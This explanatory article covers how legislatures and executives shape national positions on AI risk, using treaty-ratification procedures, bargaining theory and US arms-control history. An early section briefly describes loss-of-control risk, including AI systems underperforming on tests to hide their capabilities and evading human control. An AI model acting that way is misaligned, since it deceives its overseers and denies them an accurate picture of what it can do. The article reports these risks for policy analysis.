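# Legislatures and executives in setting national positions on AI risk

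## Who decides a country's position on AI risk

A country's position on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is the sum of what the state says, signs, votes for, enacts and does about them. The executive, meaning the president or government with its ministries and agencies, usually announces that position. The legislature is the body that passes laws, such as the US Congress or the British Parliament. It has real power over some parts of the position and very little over others, depending on the constitution and the risk.

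The risks in question are misuse, loss of human control and military use. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. Read's *Annex A*, a note for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy written around the 2023 British AI summit, gives bioweapons, propaganda and mass surveillance as examples. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 describes two ways humans could lose control. People may stop supervising AI systems properly because the systems work too fast or too opaquely, or because everyone trusts them too much. The systems may also undermine supervision themselves, for instance by underperforming on tests, which hides what they can do. Military use includes weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision, and AI in the networks leaders use to command nuclear forces.

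Not everyone accepts that the gravest of these dangers are real. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought it premature to discuss making AI safe when no one had a design for even "dog-level" AI. The Distributed AI Research Institute argued that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms AI already causes. Officials have since given the concern more weight. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, described AI systems that might evade human control as a potential future risk. The House of Lords Library found, however, that experts still disagreed about when, if ever, that risk would become significant.

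Misuse and loss of control arise mostly from products that private companies build, especially frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). A government generally needs a law to compel those companies. The armed forces, however, already take orders from the executive, which can often change how they use AI without new legislation. A legislature that objects has to use its control of spending, pass a law or apply public pressure.

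### The layers of a national position

Public statements are the easiest part of a country's position to change. Many are political commitments, which are international promises that are not legally binding and usually don't need the legislature's consent. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's factsheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, reviewed in July 2026, lists similar statements from Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan.

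Governments also set their positions through the instructions they give their negotiators and the votes those negotiators cast at the United Nations. The instructions are usually confidential, so outsiders mostly see the votes. The United States supported a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025, under President Donald Trump. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the delegation objected because the text risked "creating a global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology. The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Such resolutions do not bind states, but the votes put each government's view on record.

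The executive signs a treaty, but the treaty binds the state in international law only after ratification, which often follows a vote in the legislature and can come years after the signing. The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organization separate from the European Union (EU), opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign, according to alainberset.ch, the website of the organization's secretary general. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, but in June 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed no ratification by either.

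Legislatures have their strongest formal role in domestic law, because only they can pass a statute. A US president can issue an executive order, a written directive to federal agencies, without a vote in Congress. The order has to rest on powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president, and a successor can revoke it. China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, are an administrative measure that several agencies issued jointly, rather than a statute.

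A law on AI risk may require very little. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defense act, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The section contains no penalty, reporting duty or condition on funds, and it does not define a positive human action. It also covers only the execution of the president's decisions, while the executive branch, under Trump, pledged in May 2026 to keep a human "in the loop" for informing those decisions as well.

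The last layer is what the armed forces and agencies do. The British government's AI Security Institute tests AI systems for behavior that could lead to loss of control. It began that work without a statute, although the government said in January 2025 that it intended to give the institute one. Military conduct is much harder to observe. The Arms Control Association says armed forces are rapidly bringing AI into all aspects of their operations, potentially including nuclear command. It also finds no agreed definitions or guidelines for how AI tools might be used in nuclear operations. Outsiders therefore have no standard for checking whether a government keeps its promise of human control.

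These layers can conflict. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, as did Russia and North Korea, even though its preamble cited American, British and French affirmations of human control. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the committee stage on behalf of all three governments, criticized the text for not sufficiently reflecting the potential benefits of AI and restated their commitment to human control.

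The vote alone is a misleading guide to the three countries' declared nuclear policy, and they are less willing to accept a UN text on the subject than their declarations suggest. Section 1638 was already law when the American delegation voted no, but Congress had put nothing in it about how diplomats should vote.

### How constitutions divide the power

In a presidential system, voters choose the president and the legislature separately, and neither can normally remove the other over a disagreement about policy. A US president commands the armed forces and decides what the country says and how it votes at the UN. Congress controls statutes and money, and two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty before the president can ratify it. A president can veto a bill, but Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. Members therefore look for must-pass bills,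 whose failure would seriously harm the executive, and add their own provisions to them. The defense authorization is the standard example. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Summary of the Fiscal Year 2025 National Defense Authorization Act* counts 64 consecutive years in which the two chambers agreed on one, and section 1638 became law as part of that year's bill.

A majority parliamentary government, such as Britain usually has, holds office because its party has most of the seats in the lower chamber. Members of that chamber can remove it in a confidence vote, but those in its own party rarely want to. For that reason, and because ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable, bills the government opposes seldom pass. Ministers also conduct foreign policy. A Conservative government signed the declarations of the 2023 and 2024 AI summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, and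 its Labour successor declined to sign the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025. Neither decision required a vote in Parliament. Legislative influence in such a system often comes through private pressure from the governing party's own members, which is hard to document.

Minority and coalition governments have less freedom to act without parliament's support. A minority government has to find votes outside its own ranks for each bill, and a coalition can fall if one partner leaves. Denmark and the Netherlands often have such governments. A parliamentary motion, a vote that asks or instructs the government to act, may have no legal force in such a country but still be risky to ignore, because the parties behind it can withhold support on something else. Danish ministers also seek a mandate from a parliamentary committee before important EU negotiations. The executive still drafts,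 negotiates and commands, but it has to consider earlier whether it has enough votes in parliament.

The EU divides these powers among its institutions and between itself and its 27 member states. For most legislation, the European Commission, the EU's executive, makes a proposal, and the directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, where national ministers sit, must both agree. Treaties in the same fields also need Parliament's consent. For the Council of Europe's AI convention, the EU Council authorized signature in 2024, and Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The EU Council then approved the conclusion of the treaty in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), dated 21 April. The Council of Europe (2026) announced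 the EU's ratification on 15 May, some 20 months after signature.

None of this applies to European armies. Member states keep their own forces and cast their own votes at the UN, and their votes on military AI differ. France was the only EU member to vote against the resolution on nuclear command. Poland was the only one to abstain on a 2025 resolution about autonomous weapons, and none voted against it. The EU does take positions on civilian AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported in November that both the EU and the United States objected to a draft on the UN's role in governing non-military AI. The draft passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions.

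### What legislatures can do, and what they have done

Few legislatures hold all of the following powers:

- pass statutes that bind companies, agencies or the armed forces;
- approve a treaty, refuse it or attach conditions to it;
- grant or withhold money, or say how the executive may spend it;
- block or restrict arms sales and exports of technology such as AI chips;
- authorize or refuse the sending of troops;
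- adopt motions that ask or instruct the government to act;
- question ministers, hold hearings and demand documents;
- remove the government in a confidence vote, in parliamentary systems.

Many parliaments have begun to use some of these powers on AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organization of national parliaments, keeps a running record, *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), which covered 68 countries by 25 May 2026. It includes bills, inquiries, resolutions and working groups, but also discussion events. Algeria's entry lists a committee seminar on AI and cybercrime in much the same way that Colombia's lists an enacted law. The figure of 68 therefore shows how widely parliaments have taken an interest in AI, but it is weak evidence of how often they have changed what a state does.

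Comprehensive AI bills tend to pass one chamber and then remain pending in the other. Bahrain's appointed upper house unanimously approved a 38-article law in April 2024, Brazil's Senate passed a risk-based framework that December, and Chile's lower house passed its own in October 2025. The Inter-Parliamentary Union listed all three as still before the other chamber. Narrower bills on visible harms have gone further. Colombia raised penalties for AI-based identity fraud in July 2025, and Cyprus adopted a law on deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, in March 2026. Both laws address forms of misuse, not loss of control or weapons. EU members have had less reason to write their own general AI laws since the Union's AI Act came into effect in August 2024.

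Parliaments have also used their powers of inquiry. An Australian Senate committee held six public hearings and in November 2024 recommended legislation on high-risk uses of AI. In March 2025 the transitional assembly of Burkina Faso asked the digital minister to explain the country's progress on AI, and the government answered with its strategy for using AI in fields such as health and education. In Argentina, a draft resolution would ask the security ministry to report on the tools and functions of its new AI unit. Each inquiry concerned a policy or body that the executive was already handling, or a gap that only new legislation could fill.

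### Why the executive starts ahead

An executive can take a position with a speech or a message to one ambassador. A legislature needs a majority, often in two chambers, and time on a crowded agenda. The United States reversed its position on military AI when a new administration gave its delegation a new instruction. Any member of Congress who objected did so after the delegation had voted. In Britain, Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Ministers had published no bill by January 2026, so members of Parliament could press them about the promise but had no government text to amend.

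The executive also speaks for the state abroad, and other governments negotiate with it alone. This matters most when decisions require consensus. In Geneva in November 2026, states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified, ended a week of talks on autonomous weapons by agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Under the consensus rule, one government's instructions to its delegation can be enough to stop an agreement, which leaves parliaments with no treaty to approve or reject.

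Finally, the executive holds the secret information, including intelligence assessments and the details of military systems. In January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, asked ministers how they would keep advanced AI controllable and cited the MI5 chief's warning of October 2025. He could cite it because the MI5 chief had chosen to give it in public, but any classified assessments behind it stayed with the government.

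## Bargaining when a legislature must consent

An executive that wants other countries to limit frontier AI has to agree terms with foreign governments and, if those terms need a vote at home, win a majority for them. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described such negotiations as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain at the international level to reach a tentative agreement, and each negotiator's own side then decides at the domestic level whether to ratify it.

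A government's win-set is the set of all agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home in a yes-or-no vote. Legislators choose between the deal and no deal, so a member who would prefer a better agreement can't vote for one. A legislature that amends the text has in effect rejected it unless the other parties accept the change. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

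Putnam uses "ratification" for any domestic decision, formal or informal, that is needed to endorse or carry out an agreement. In 1930, for instance, Japan's armed forces had a special role in approving a naval treaty. This broad meaning is useful for AI because a government that makes a political commitment to restrict what private companies train may still need the legislature to pass a statute afterwards to fulfill it.

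A negotiator who makes a promise in good faith but can't get it approved commits what Putnam calls involuntary defection. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. A 1974 trade law then guaranteed future agreements a yes-or-no vote without amendments, partly to reassure other governments. Governments that doubt a negotiator can deliver have reason to ask for more in return for the risk.

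### A worked example

In this example, limits on frontier training range from 0 (no limits, the status quo) to 10 (strict limits). Each actor prefers outcomes closer to its own ideal. The home executive's ideal is 4 and the foreign state's is 9.

The executive gains from any deal closer to its ideal of 4 than the status quo of 0 is, so its upper limit is 8. The foreign state prefers everything on the scale to 0. Both governments prefer 4 to anything below it, so a deal can fall anywhere between 4 and 8, depending on how well each side bargains. Suppose that they would settle on 6.

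If the home legislature must consent, the outcome also depends on its deciding member, whose vote completes the required majority. A deciding member with an ideal of 2 accepts deals only up to 4, assuming a yes vote at 4, where the member is indifferent between the deal and the status quo. The negotiators settle on exactly 4 because both prefer it to anything lower. If the member's ideal is 0, the member prefers the status quo to any deal and rejects them all. If it is 7, the member prefers every deal on the scale to the status quo, so the consent vote adds no constraint.

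| Deciding member's ideal | Deals the legislature accepts | Outcome | Distance from the executive's ideal | Distance from the foreign state's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | all | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | up to 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | up to 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.5 | up to 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 0 | none | 0 (no deal) | 4 | 9 |

The power to consent lets a legislature block an agreement or weaken it, but not force a stronger one. Members whose ideal is 7 would like stricter limits than 6. But if the executive brings home a 5, they can choose only between that and no agreement (0), so they will accept it. They may threaten beforehand to reject anything below 6, but the executive has little reason to believe them.

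The executive can also decline to make any agreement. Putnam points out that a chief negotiator can, in effect, veto deals that the legislature would accept. His main example is President Woodrow Wilson, who in 1919 refused reservations that would probably have won the Versailles Treaty its Senate majority. A legislature that wants stricter limits than the executive does has to use another power, such as passing a domestic statute.

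In the example, rejection ends the matter, but Humphreys argues in *Strategic Ratification* that in trade and peace negotiations it often reopens the talks. In his model, two negotiators take turns making offers, and a third player must approve any deal they reach. If that player refuses, the status quo continues for another round and the bargaining resumes. All three players prefer any deal to none, and prefer to get a given deal sooner. Earlier models would give the third player no influence in this situation. Humphreys finds that a patient third player can refuse one negotiator's offer because it expects a better one from the other.

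A legislature with an ideal of 7 could therefore reject a 5 in the hope of getting a 7 in the next round, and the foreign state would benefit. This works only if the executive resumes negotiations and the legislature tolerates delay. Members who want strict limits because they think the danger is close may find delay hard to accept, since companies would keep training without limits while the legislature holds out for a 7.

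### What makes a win-set larger or smaller

Requiring a larger majority narrows the range of deals that can pass. With a simple majority in a chamber of 100, the 51st most willing member decides. Under the two-thirds rule for treaties in the US Senate, the 67th decides if everyone votes. If the 51st member's ideal is 3 and the 67th's is 2, the strictest deal that can pass falls from 6 to 4. Strict party discipline widens the range when the governing party has the votes, because the negotiator can count on its members' support. This is one reason a British prime minister can usually promise more than an American president.

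Members also differ in how bad they think having no agreement would be. The worse it looks to them, the more deals they will accept. Putnam expects large, self-sufficient countries to have smaller win-sets because most of their citizens lose little when talks fail. With AI, much of the disagreement is about how much harm having no agreement would do. A member who thinks talk of losing control is premature sees little harm in carrying on without one, while a member who expects a dangerous race between countries may accept a deal that is far from ideal. The example leaves out this disagreement because it treats 0 as a fixed point that everyone understands in the same way.

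The model also has only one issue, whereas real negotiations usually cover several. The deciding member with an ideal of 2 would reject a 5 because it is 3 points from that ideal, while the status quo is only 2 points away. But if the foreign state added a trade concession that the member valued at more than one point on the scale, the 5 would pass. Putnam stresses that such offers work best when aimed at wavering members. A larger concession that benefits the whole country may change no votes.

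Publicity can also shrink a win-set, because it tends to bring in groups that worry less about failure. Many diplomats value secrecy for this reason. Wilson took the opposite approach in 1919, touring the United States in the hope that a wider public would help his treaty, but the tour failed.

### Whether a reluctant legislature helps its negotiator

The table shows that, surprisingly, an executive can do better when it needs the legislature's consent. When the deciding member's ideal is 2, the executive gets its own ideal of 4 instead of the 6 it would have reached alone. The foreign state has to accept 4 because the legislature would reject anything higher. The economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of advantage in 1960, writing that a negotiator's power "often rests on a manifest inability to make concessions". The idea that a constraint at home brings leverage abroad is now known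 as Schelling's conjecture.

Negotiators do try to use the need for legislative consent as leverage. During the Panama Canal talks, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But Schelling himself recognized that a negotiator with no room to move could cause a stalemate.

In the table, the executive's advantage is gone at a deciding ideal of 1, and below 1 the executive is worse off than it was without the legislature. Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, reached a similar conclusion with a formal model of trade talks. In their model, a hawkish (protectionist) legislature helps the negotiator only if it is not too hawkish. When they added an election that left the executive unsure of the legislature's exact preferences, greater division between the two made ratification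 more likely to fail and reduced the executive's influence over the foreign country.

Most of the early models constrained only one side. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, gave both negotiators a ratifier to satisfy. A heavily constrained negotiator still did better against one with a low or medium constraint. But Tarar found that the opposite of Schelling's prediction could occur when the two sides had incomplete information. Governments normally do have incomplete information. According to Putnam, those at the Bonn economic summit of 1978 were usually wrong about each other's domestic politics.

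Humphreys is more favorable to the conjecture. In one of his numerical examples, a negotiator gains from a hawkish ratifier, and gains more the more hawkish it is. This doesn't contradict Milner and Rosendorff, because he assumes that the ratifier prefers every possible deal to none, which rules out the kind of legislature that causes the harm in the table, one that would rather have no agreement. Even so, he constructs a case in which both negotiators lose. They are impatient, the ratifier is patient, and one negotiator can win its approval with the least loss to itself by making a concession that hurts the other.

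Voters can also undermine this logic. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models citizens who choose leaders based on what they expect from them in later negotiations. In the model, hawkish leaders have a bargaining advantage, but that advantage can lead them to reject deals that would benefit both countries. In extreme cases, hawks agree to worse deals than doves would.

These results are all theoretical, and there is less evidence from actual negotiations. König and Slapin (2004), in *Bringing Parliaments Back In*, tested the idea on the talks that produced the EU's 1997 Amsterdam Treaty. They compared the positions of the 15 member governments with the final treaty on more than 200 issues. To estimate what each parliament would accept, they used opinion polls of voters who supported its decisive parties. Governments with strong parliamentary constraints tended to get their way more often.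 A moderate division between government and parliament seemed to help, while a deep one did not.

Denmark came closest to getting what it wanted. It also had unusually strict rules for approving the treaty, which required either a five-sixths majority in parliament or a referendum. Other governments remembered that Danish voters had rejected the previous EU treaty in 1992.

The study's evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Only a few governments were both divided and constrained, most of them in a single policy area. Sweden came close to its preferred result even though its division was, under the theory, too deep to help. A government may also end up near the final text simply because other governments wanted the same thing. In a related argument about trade, Meunier and co-authors attribute the EU's frequent successes against the United States to the bargaining power that its institutional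 arrangements give its negotiators.

A president who wants strict international limits on AI gains no leverage from a Congress that wants almost none. In the example, the executive wants weaker limits than the foreign state does, so a reluctant legislature pulls the deal toward the executive's ideal. Suppose instead that the executive's ideal is 8, the foreign state's is 5, and they would have settled on 6.5 on their own. A deciding member with an ideal of 2 still brings the deal down to 4, which leaves the executive much worse off.

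### Influence without a vote

An executive that expects trouble in the legislature may drop, soften or delay a proposal before any vote, or choose a form that needs no consent. This is called anticipated reaction. Putnam notes that the expectation of rejection can end a negotiation without any formal step at home. He quotes President Jimmy Carter's memoirs on the two-thirds rule: "many treaties are never considered for ratification".

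Recorded votes are a poor measure of a legislature's influence. An executive that can predict the vote will usually not submit an agreement that would fail, so rejections happen when it misjudges the legislature or wants a vote for some other reason. A powerful legislature could in principle go decades without rejecting a treaty.

The political scientist James Lindsay developed this point for the US Congress in the early 1990s. He argued that scholars who counted only the foreign policy laws Congress passed were underestimating its influence. Besides anticipated reaction, he pointed to procedure and public debate. Congress can require an agency to report, consult or set up a new office, which changes who takes part in a decision without dictating the result. Members can also use hearings and speeches to change public opinion, and so make a policy politically harder for the president to pursue.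 Hardly any of this would appear in a list of votes on the substance of policy.

Claims that an executive has anticipated its legislature's reaction are easy to make but hard to verify. An executive that never clashes with its legislature may fear it, agree with it or ignore it, and the public record could look the same in each case. The executive's word is not enough, because negotiators have an incentive to exaggerate the opposition at home. One British diplomat quoted by Putnam called complaints about domestic constraints "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". Executives can also misjudge their legislatures. If ministers abandon a proposal that parliament would have passed, parliament has had influence that none of its members intended.

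### How to tell whether a legislature changed a position

A claim that a legislature changed what the state did should therefore pass four tests:

- **Timing.** The pressure, or a good reason to expect it, came before the change.
- **Stated reasons.** Officials gave the legislature as a reason, preferably in private records or when they had nothing to gain by saying so.
- **A rival cause.** An election, a new leader, a foreign demand or a shift in public opinion doesn't explain the change just as well.
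- **What the executive would otherwise have done.** Earlier drafts, instructions or plans show that it had intended something different.

The fourth test is the hardest and the most important. The best evidence is a proposal from before the legislature objected, compared with the version that followed, because without that comparison even perfect timing may be a coincidence.

Carter's promise on oil prices shows how the tests work. At the Bonn summit of 1978, he promised to end price controls on American oil by the end of 1980, as part of a package in which Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies. Congressional opponents had blocked decontrol under three presidents. In April 1979, Carter chose to use his administrative powers to lift the controls gradually, and American prices reached world levels by October 1981.

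The timing is consistent with congressional influence, since Congress opposed decontrol before Carter promised it. The stated reasons are consistent with it too, but they are less reliable, because Carter had good reason to give them whether or not they were true. Before the summit, he sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn and then persuaded the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, that immediate decontrol was politically impossible.

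Opposition from Carter's own advisers is also a strong rival explanation for the delay. His closest political aides opposed decontrol, and his domestic advisers managed to postpone the costly step until after the 1980 presidential election. With a friendlier Congress, Carter might have moved faster, because his senior economic officials wanted a tougher energy policy, but his aides might equally have held him back. Congress probably influenced the method of decontrol, because Carter acted without a new statute. Its effect on the date is much less certain, and it did not prevent decontrol.

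The same tests rule out some claims that Congress shaped US positions on AI. The United States reversed its UN vote on military AI after a new president took office, and the change of president is enough to explain the reversal unless there is evidence that Congress pressed for it. Section 1638, on human control of nuclear decisions, became law a month after Biden and Xi affirmed much the same principle. Unless earlier pressure from members prompted Biden's statement, Congress was endorsing a position that the executive already held.

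## Approving or refusing treaties

A signed treaty shows what the executive was willing to accept. Anyone can compare it with the terms on which the legislature consented, if it did, so treaty votes are unusually good evidence of whether a legislature changed a national position.

### The steps in Washington and London

In the United States, the executive negotiates and signs a treaty, and the president sends it to the Senate. The Foreign Relations Committee may hold hearings and vote on it, or do nothing. The committee has no deadline, and a treaty still waiting when a Congress ends goes back to it. If the committee acts, it drafts a resolution of consent, to which senators can attach conditions. Some conditions concern only the president, such as a requirement to report. Others change what the country is accepting, so the other parties have to agree to them. A simple majority can add a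 condition, but the resolution needs two-thirds of the senators present. The president can then ratify the treaty, by signing a formal document and delivering it to the other parties or to whoever keeps the treaty's records, or decide not to.

The British Parliament has a weaker power, which the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 put into law. Ministers must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before they ratify it. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, ministers who still want to ratify must explain why, and another 21 days begin. The Commons can repeat this without limit, so a majority could block a treaty indefinitely. If only the House of Lords objects, ministers can ratify the treaty after explaining why they still want to. Neither chamber can attach conditions, the government doesn't have to schedule a debate, and ministers can skip the procedure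 in exceptional cases. In the Act's first decade, the Commons never voted against a treaty.

The main difference is what happens when legislators do nothing. A treaty stays unratified if the Senate does not act on it, whereas the British government can ratify one after 21 sitting days if Parliament does not object.

### The Senate refuses the test ban

*The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, lists 15 major arms control agreements that the United States reached with the Soviet Union or Russia after 1945, some of which include many other countries. Thirteen won approval, one never reached a vote, and the Senate rejected one.

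The rejected agreement was the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, a ban on all nuclear explosions that President Bill Clinton signed in 1996. In the autumn of 1999 the Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, was confident he had the votes to defeat it and offered the Democrats a quick vote. The Arms Control Association reports that the deal bypassed the Foreign Relations Committee and allowed each party's leaders only one amendment. That left the administration little room to win over doubtful senators with conditions. Accounts differ on whether the deal allowed 14 or 18 hours of debate.

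The Democrats accepted because they feared the treaty would otherwise not come up until the middle of 2001 or later. According to the Acronym Institute, they also thought that continued inaction could do as much harm as defeat. They soon regretted accepting. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, but talks on a delay collapsed on 13 October, and the Senate voted that evening. The Congressional Record (1999) shows 48 in favor, 51 against and one senator answering "present", which left the treaty 19 votes short. The USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) reports that only four Republicans voted for it. According to Dannheisser's *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved* (1999), this was the first time in the nuclear age that the Senate had turned down an arms control agreement.

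Clinton had signed the nuclear test ban treaty and wanted to ratify it, but Congress refused to accept a permanent obligation. This changed the country's legal position but not its practice, since the United States kept its moratorium on nuclear tests, which went back to a 1992 law. International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999) found that Republican opponents of the treaty still supported the moratorium.

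### SALT II, a treaty that never reached a vote

In June 1979, President Jimmy Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. Carter had already cancelled the new B-1 bomber, and many senators thought him soft on defense. The administration needed a hawkish senator to vouch for the treaty. Henry Jackson, a Democrat, compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, and the Republican leader, Howard Baker, also opposed it.

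Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat from Georgia whose lead other senators followed on military questions, would support the treaty only if Carter raised defense spending. Carter publicly resisted this demand in July. In August Nunn and two colleagues asked for real growth of at least 4 to 5 percent, compared with the 3 percent Carter had requested. Carter conceded part of the demand in October and announced an increase of around 4 percent on 12 December, but Nunn was still not satisfied. Less than two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter withdrew the treaty from consideration.

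Dan Caldwell, a historian of the episode whom Kreps and colleagues cite, thinks the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in mid-to-late August. Nobody can check that, but there is better evidence that Nunn influenced defense spending. Carter stated his own figure, publicly resisted a higher one, and then moved most of the way toward it. He later acknowledged that Nunn had used the treaty to extract the promise of more spending. Worsening relations with Moscow and the hostage crisis in Iran were also pushing spending up by then, so Nunn wasn't responsible for the whole increase, but he got much of what he had asked for. The Senate never voted on the treaty, and the United States broadly kept to its limits until 1986 without ratifying it.

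### Consent at a price

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, storing and using chemical weapons, reached the Senate in 1993. The Clinton administration called off a planned vote in 1996 because it expected to lose. The next year it bargained with Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, who wanted to shrink the foreign affairs bureaucracy. Clinton agreed to merge the government's arms control agency into the State Department. He also wrote to Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, promising to withdraw from the convention if other countries used it to spread chemical weapons technology. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect.

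The Senate's resolution approving the Chemical Weapons Convention contained 28 conditions. Under one of them, samples that international inspectors collected in the United States could not be sent to laboratories abroad. In 1998 Congress also let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Critics objected that other governments could copy both exceptions and so weaken inspections everywhere. Unlike Nunn's demands, these exceptions limited the treaty's own verification system.

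President Barack Obama and his Russian counterpart signed New START in April 2010. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Obama needed at least nine Republican votes for the Senate to approve it. Republicans largely left the bargaining to Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona, a longtime opponent of arms control, and the administration had at least 30 exchanges with him. When Obama submitted the treaty in May, he promised $80 billion over ten years to modernize the nuclear weapons complex. After Republicans made large gains in the November elections, he added $4.1 billion, for a total of about $85 billion. He also assured senators in writing that the treaty would not limit missile defense.

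Kyl withdrew his support anyway. The administration turned to another Republican, Bob Corker of Tennessee, and kept the money in the package. The Senate consented to the treaty in December by 71 votes to 26.

The Senate's influence is clearest in the last $4.1 billion, because Obama had already named a lower figure. Its influence on the first $80 billion is harder to judge. Obama offered that money because he expected Kyl's demands, and he said it was more than he would have preferred, but he also agreed that the complex needed modernizing. Even a president without a treaty to pass would probably have spent some of it.

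### Why hawkish presidents pay less

Kreps and colleagues argue that a dovish president could have made peace with communist China, though people often say that only a fierce anticommunist like Richard Nixon could have done it. In their view, a dove would have had to concede more at home, and they call these extra concessions a ratification premium.

Their formal model starts from how much a politician values military strength. Let *m* be the share of its resources that the home country spends on its military and *f* the share that the foreign country spends. A politician's satisfaction is:

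(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

The first part is what remains for other uses, and the second is the benefit of being strong relative to the adversary. Hawks have a higher *g*.

Suppose the home country spends 0.2 and the adversary 0.1. A hawk with a *g* of 0.9 prefers 0.2, and so wants to cut only if the adversary does. If the adversary actually halved its effort to 0.05, the hawk's preferred level would fall to about 0.16. A dove with a *g* of 0.4 already prefers 0.1 and would welcome a cut in its own country's spending even if the adversary cheated.

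Most senators know less than the president about whether the adversary will comply with a treaty. When a hawkish president signs one, they can infer that the president trusts the other side. They learn much less from a dove's signature, because a dove might have signed without that trust. They therefore look to a colleague who knows the subject and is more hawkish than the president. If that colleague wants smaller arms cuts, the president has to offer something in return for the endorsement, usually more military spending in an area the treaty doesn't cover.

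In the model, senators can trust an endorsement even though the president bought it, because they see the payment. An informed hawk would demand far more to endorse a dangerous treaty than a safe one, so a modest payment suggests that the treaty is safe.

The researchers then compared two pairs of agreements, each with one Republican and one Democratic president, using archives, interviews and published accounts. Congress approved Nixon's 1972 arms limits, with only two senators opposed. Nixon promised the military new submarines and bombers, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said these were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway". Carter had to offer military increases he didn't want. In the second pair, George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty passed 95 to 0 in 2003, although it had no verification system of its own. Obama's New START made broadly similar cuts and added new inspections,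 yet he had to promise the modernization money to win approval.

The pattern fits, but two pairs are little evidence, and some details fit badly. The researchers ranked senators from dove to hawk by a score of their general left-right voting, which put Nunn slightly to the left of the senator whose vote would have decided SALT II. In the model, an endorser in that position would need no concessions. Either the score misses Nunn's hawkishness on defense or he had some other reason to bargain. Conditions also differed within the second pair, since Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008 and the inspections Bush relied on had expired. Republicans may have opposed Obama to deny him a victory, and the researchers accept that this is nearly impossible to distinguish from sincere hawkishness.

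Republican presidents won larger majorities, but the two parties' ratification rates did not differ significantly.

### Who decides what a treaty means

A president may also interpret a treaty differently from how an earlier administration explained it to the Senate. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defenses against nuclear missiles. In 1985 Ronald Reagan's administration announced a broader interpretation that would allow it to develop and test space-based defenses using new technologies such as lasers. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, argued that the secret record of the negotiations supported this interpretation.

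Nunn, by then chairman of the Armed Services Committee, examined that record himself, along with the Senate's 1972 hearings and the two governments' later conduct. He concluded in speeches to the Senate in March 1987 that Nixon's officials had presented the stricter reading when they asked the Senate for its consent. He argued that senators could not know what they were approving if a later president could discard those explanations.

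In May 1988, the Senate voted 93 to 5 to consent to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. The Senate made its consent conditional on the United States interpreting the treaty as the president and the Senate had both understood it at the time. A president who wanted a different interpretation would need the Senate's consent or a new statute. Reagan ratified the treaty but disputed that the Senate could limit his constitutional powers in this way. The Senate has since reaffirmed the principle, including in its resolution on New START.

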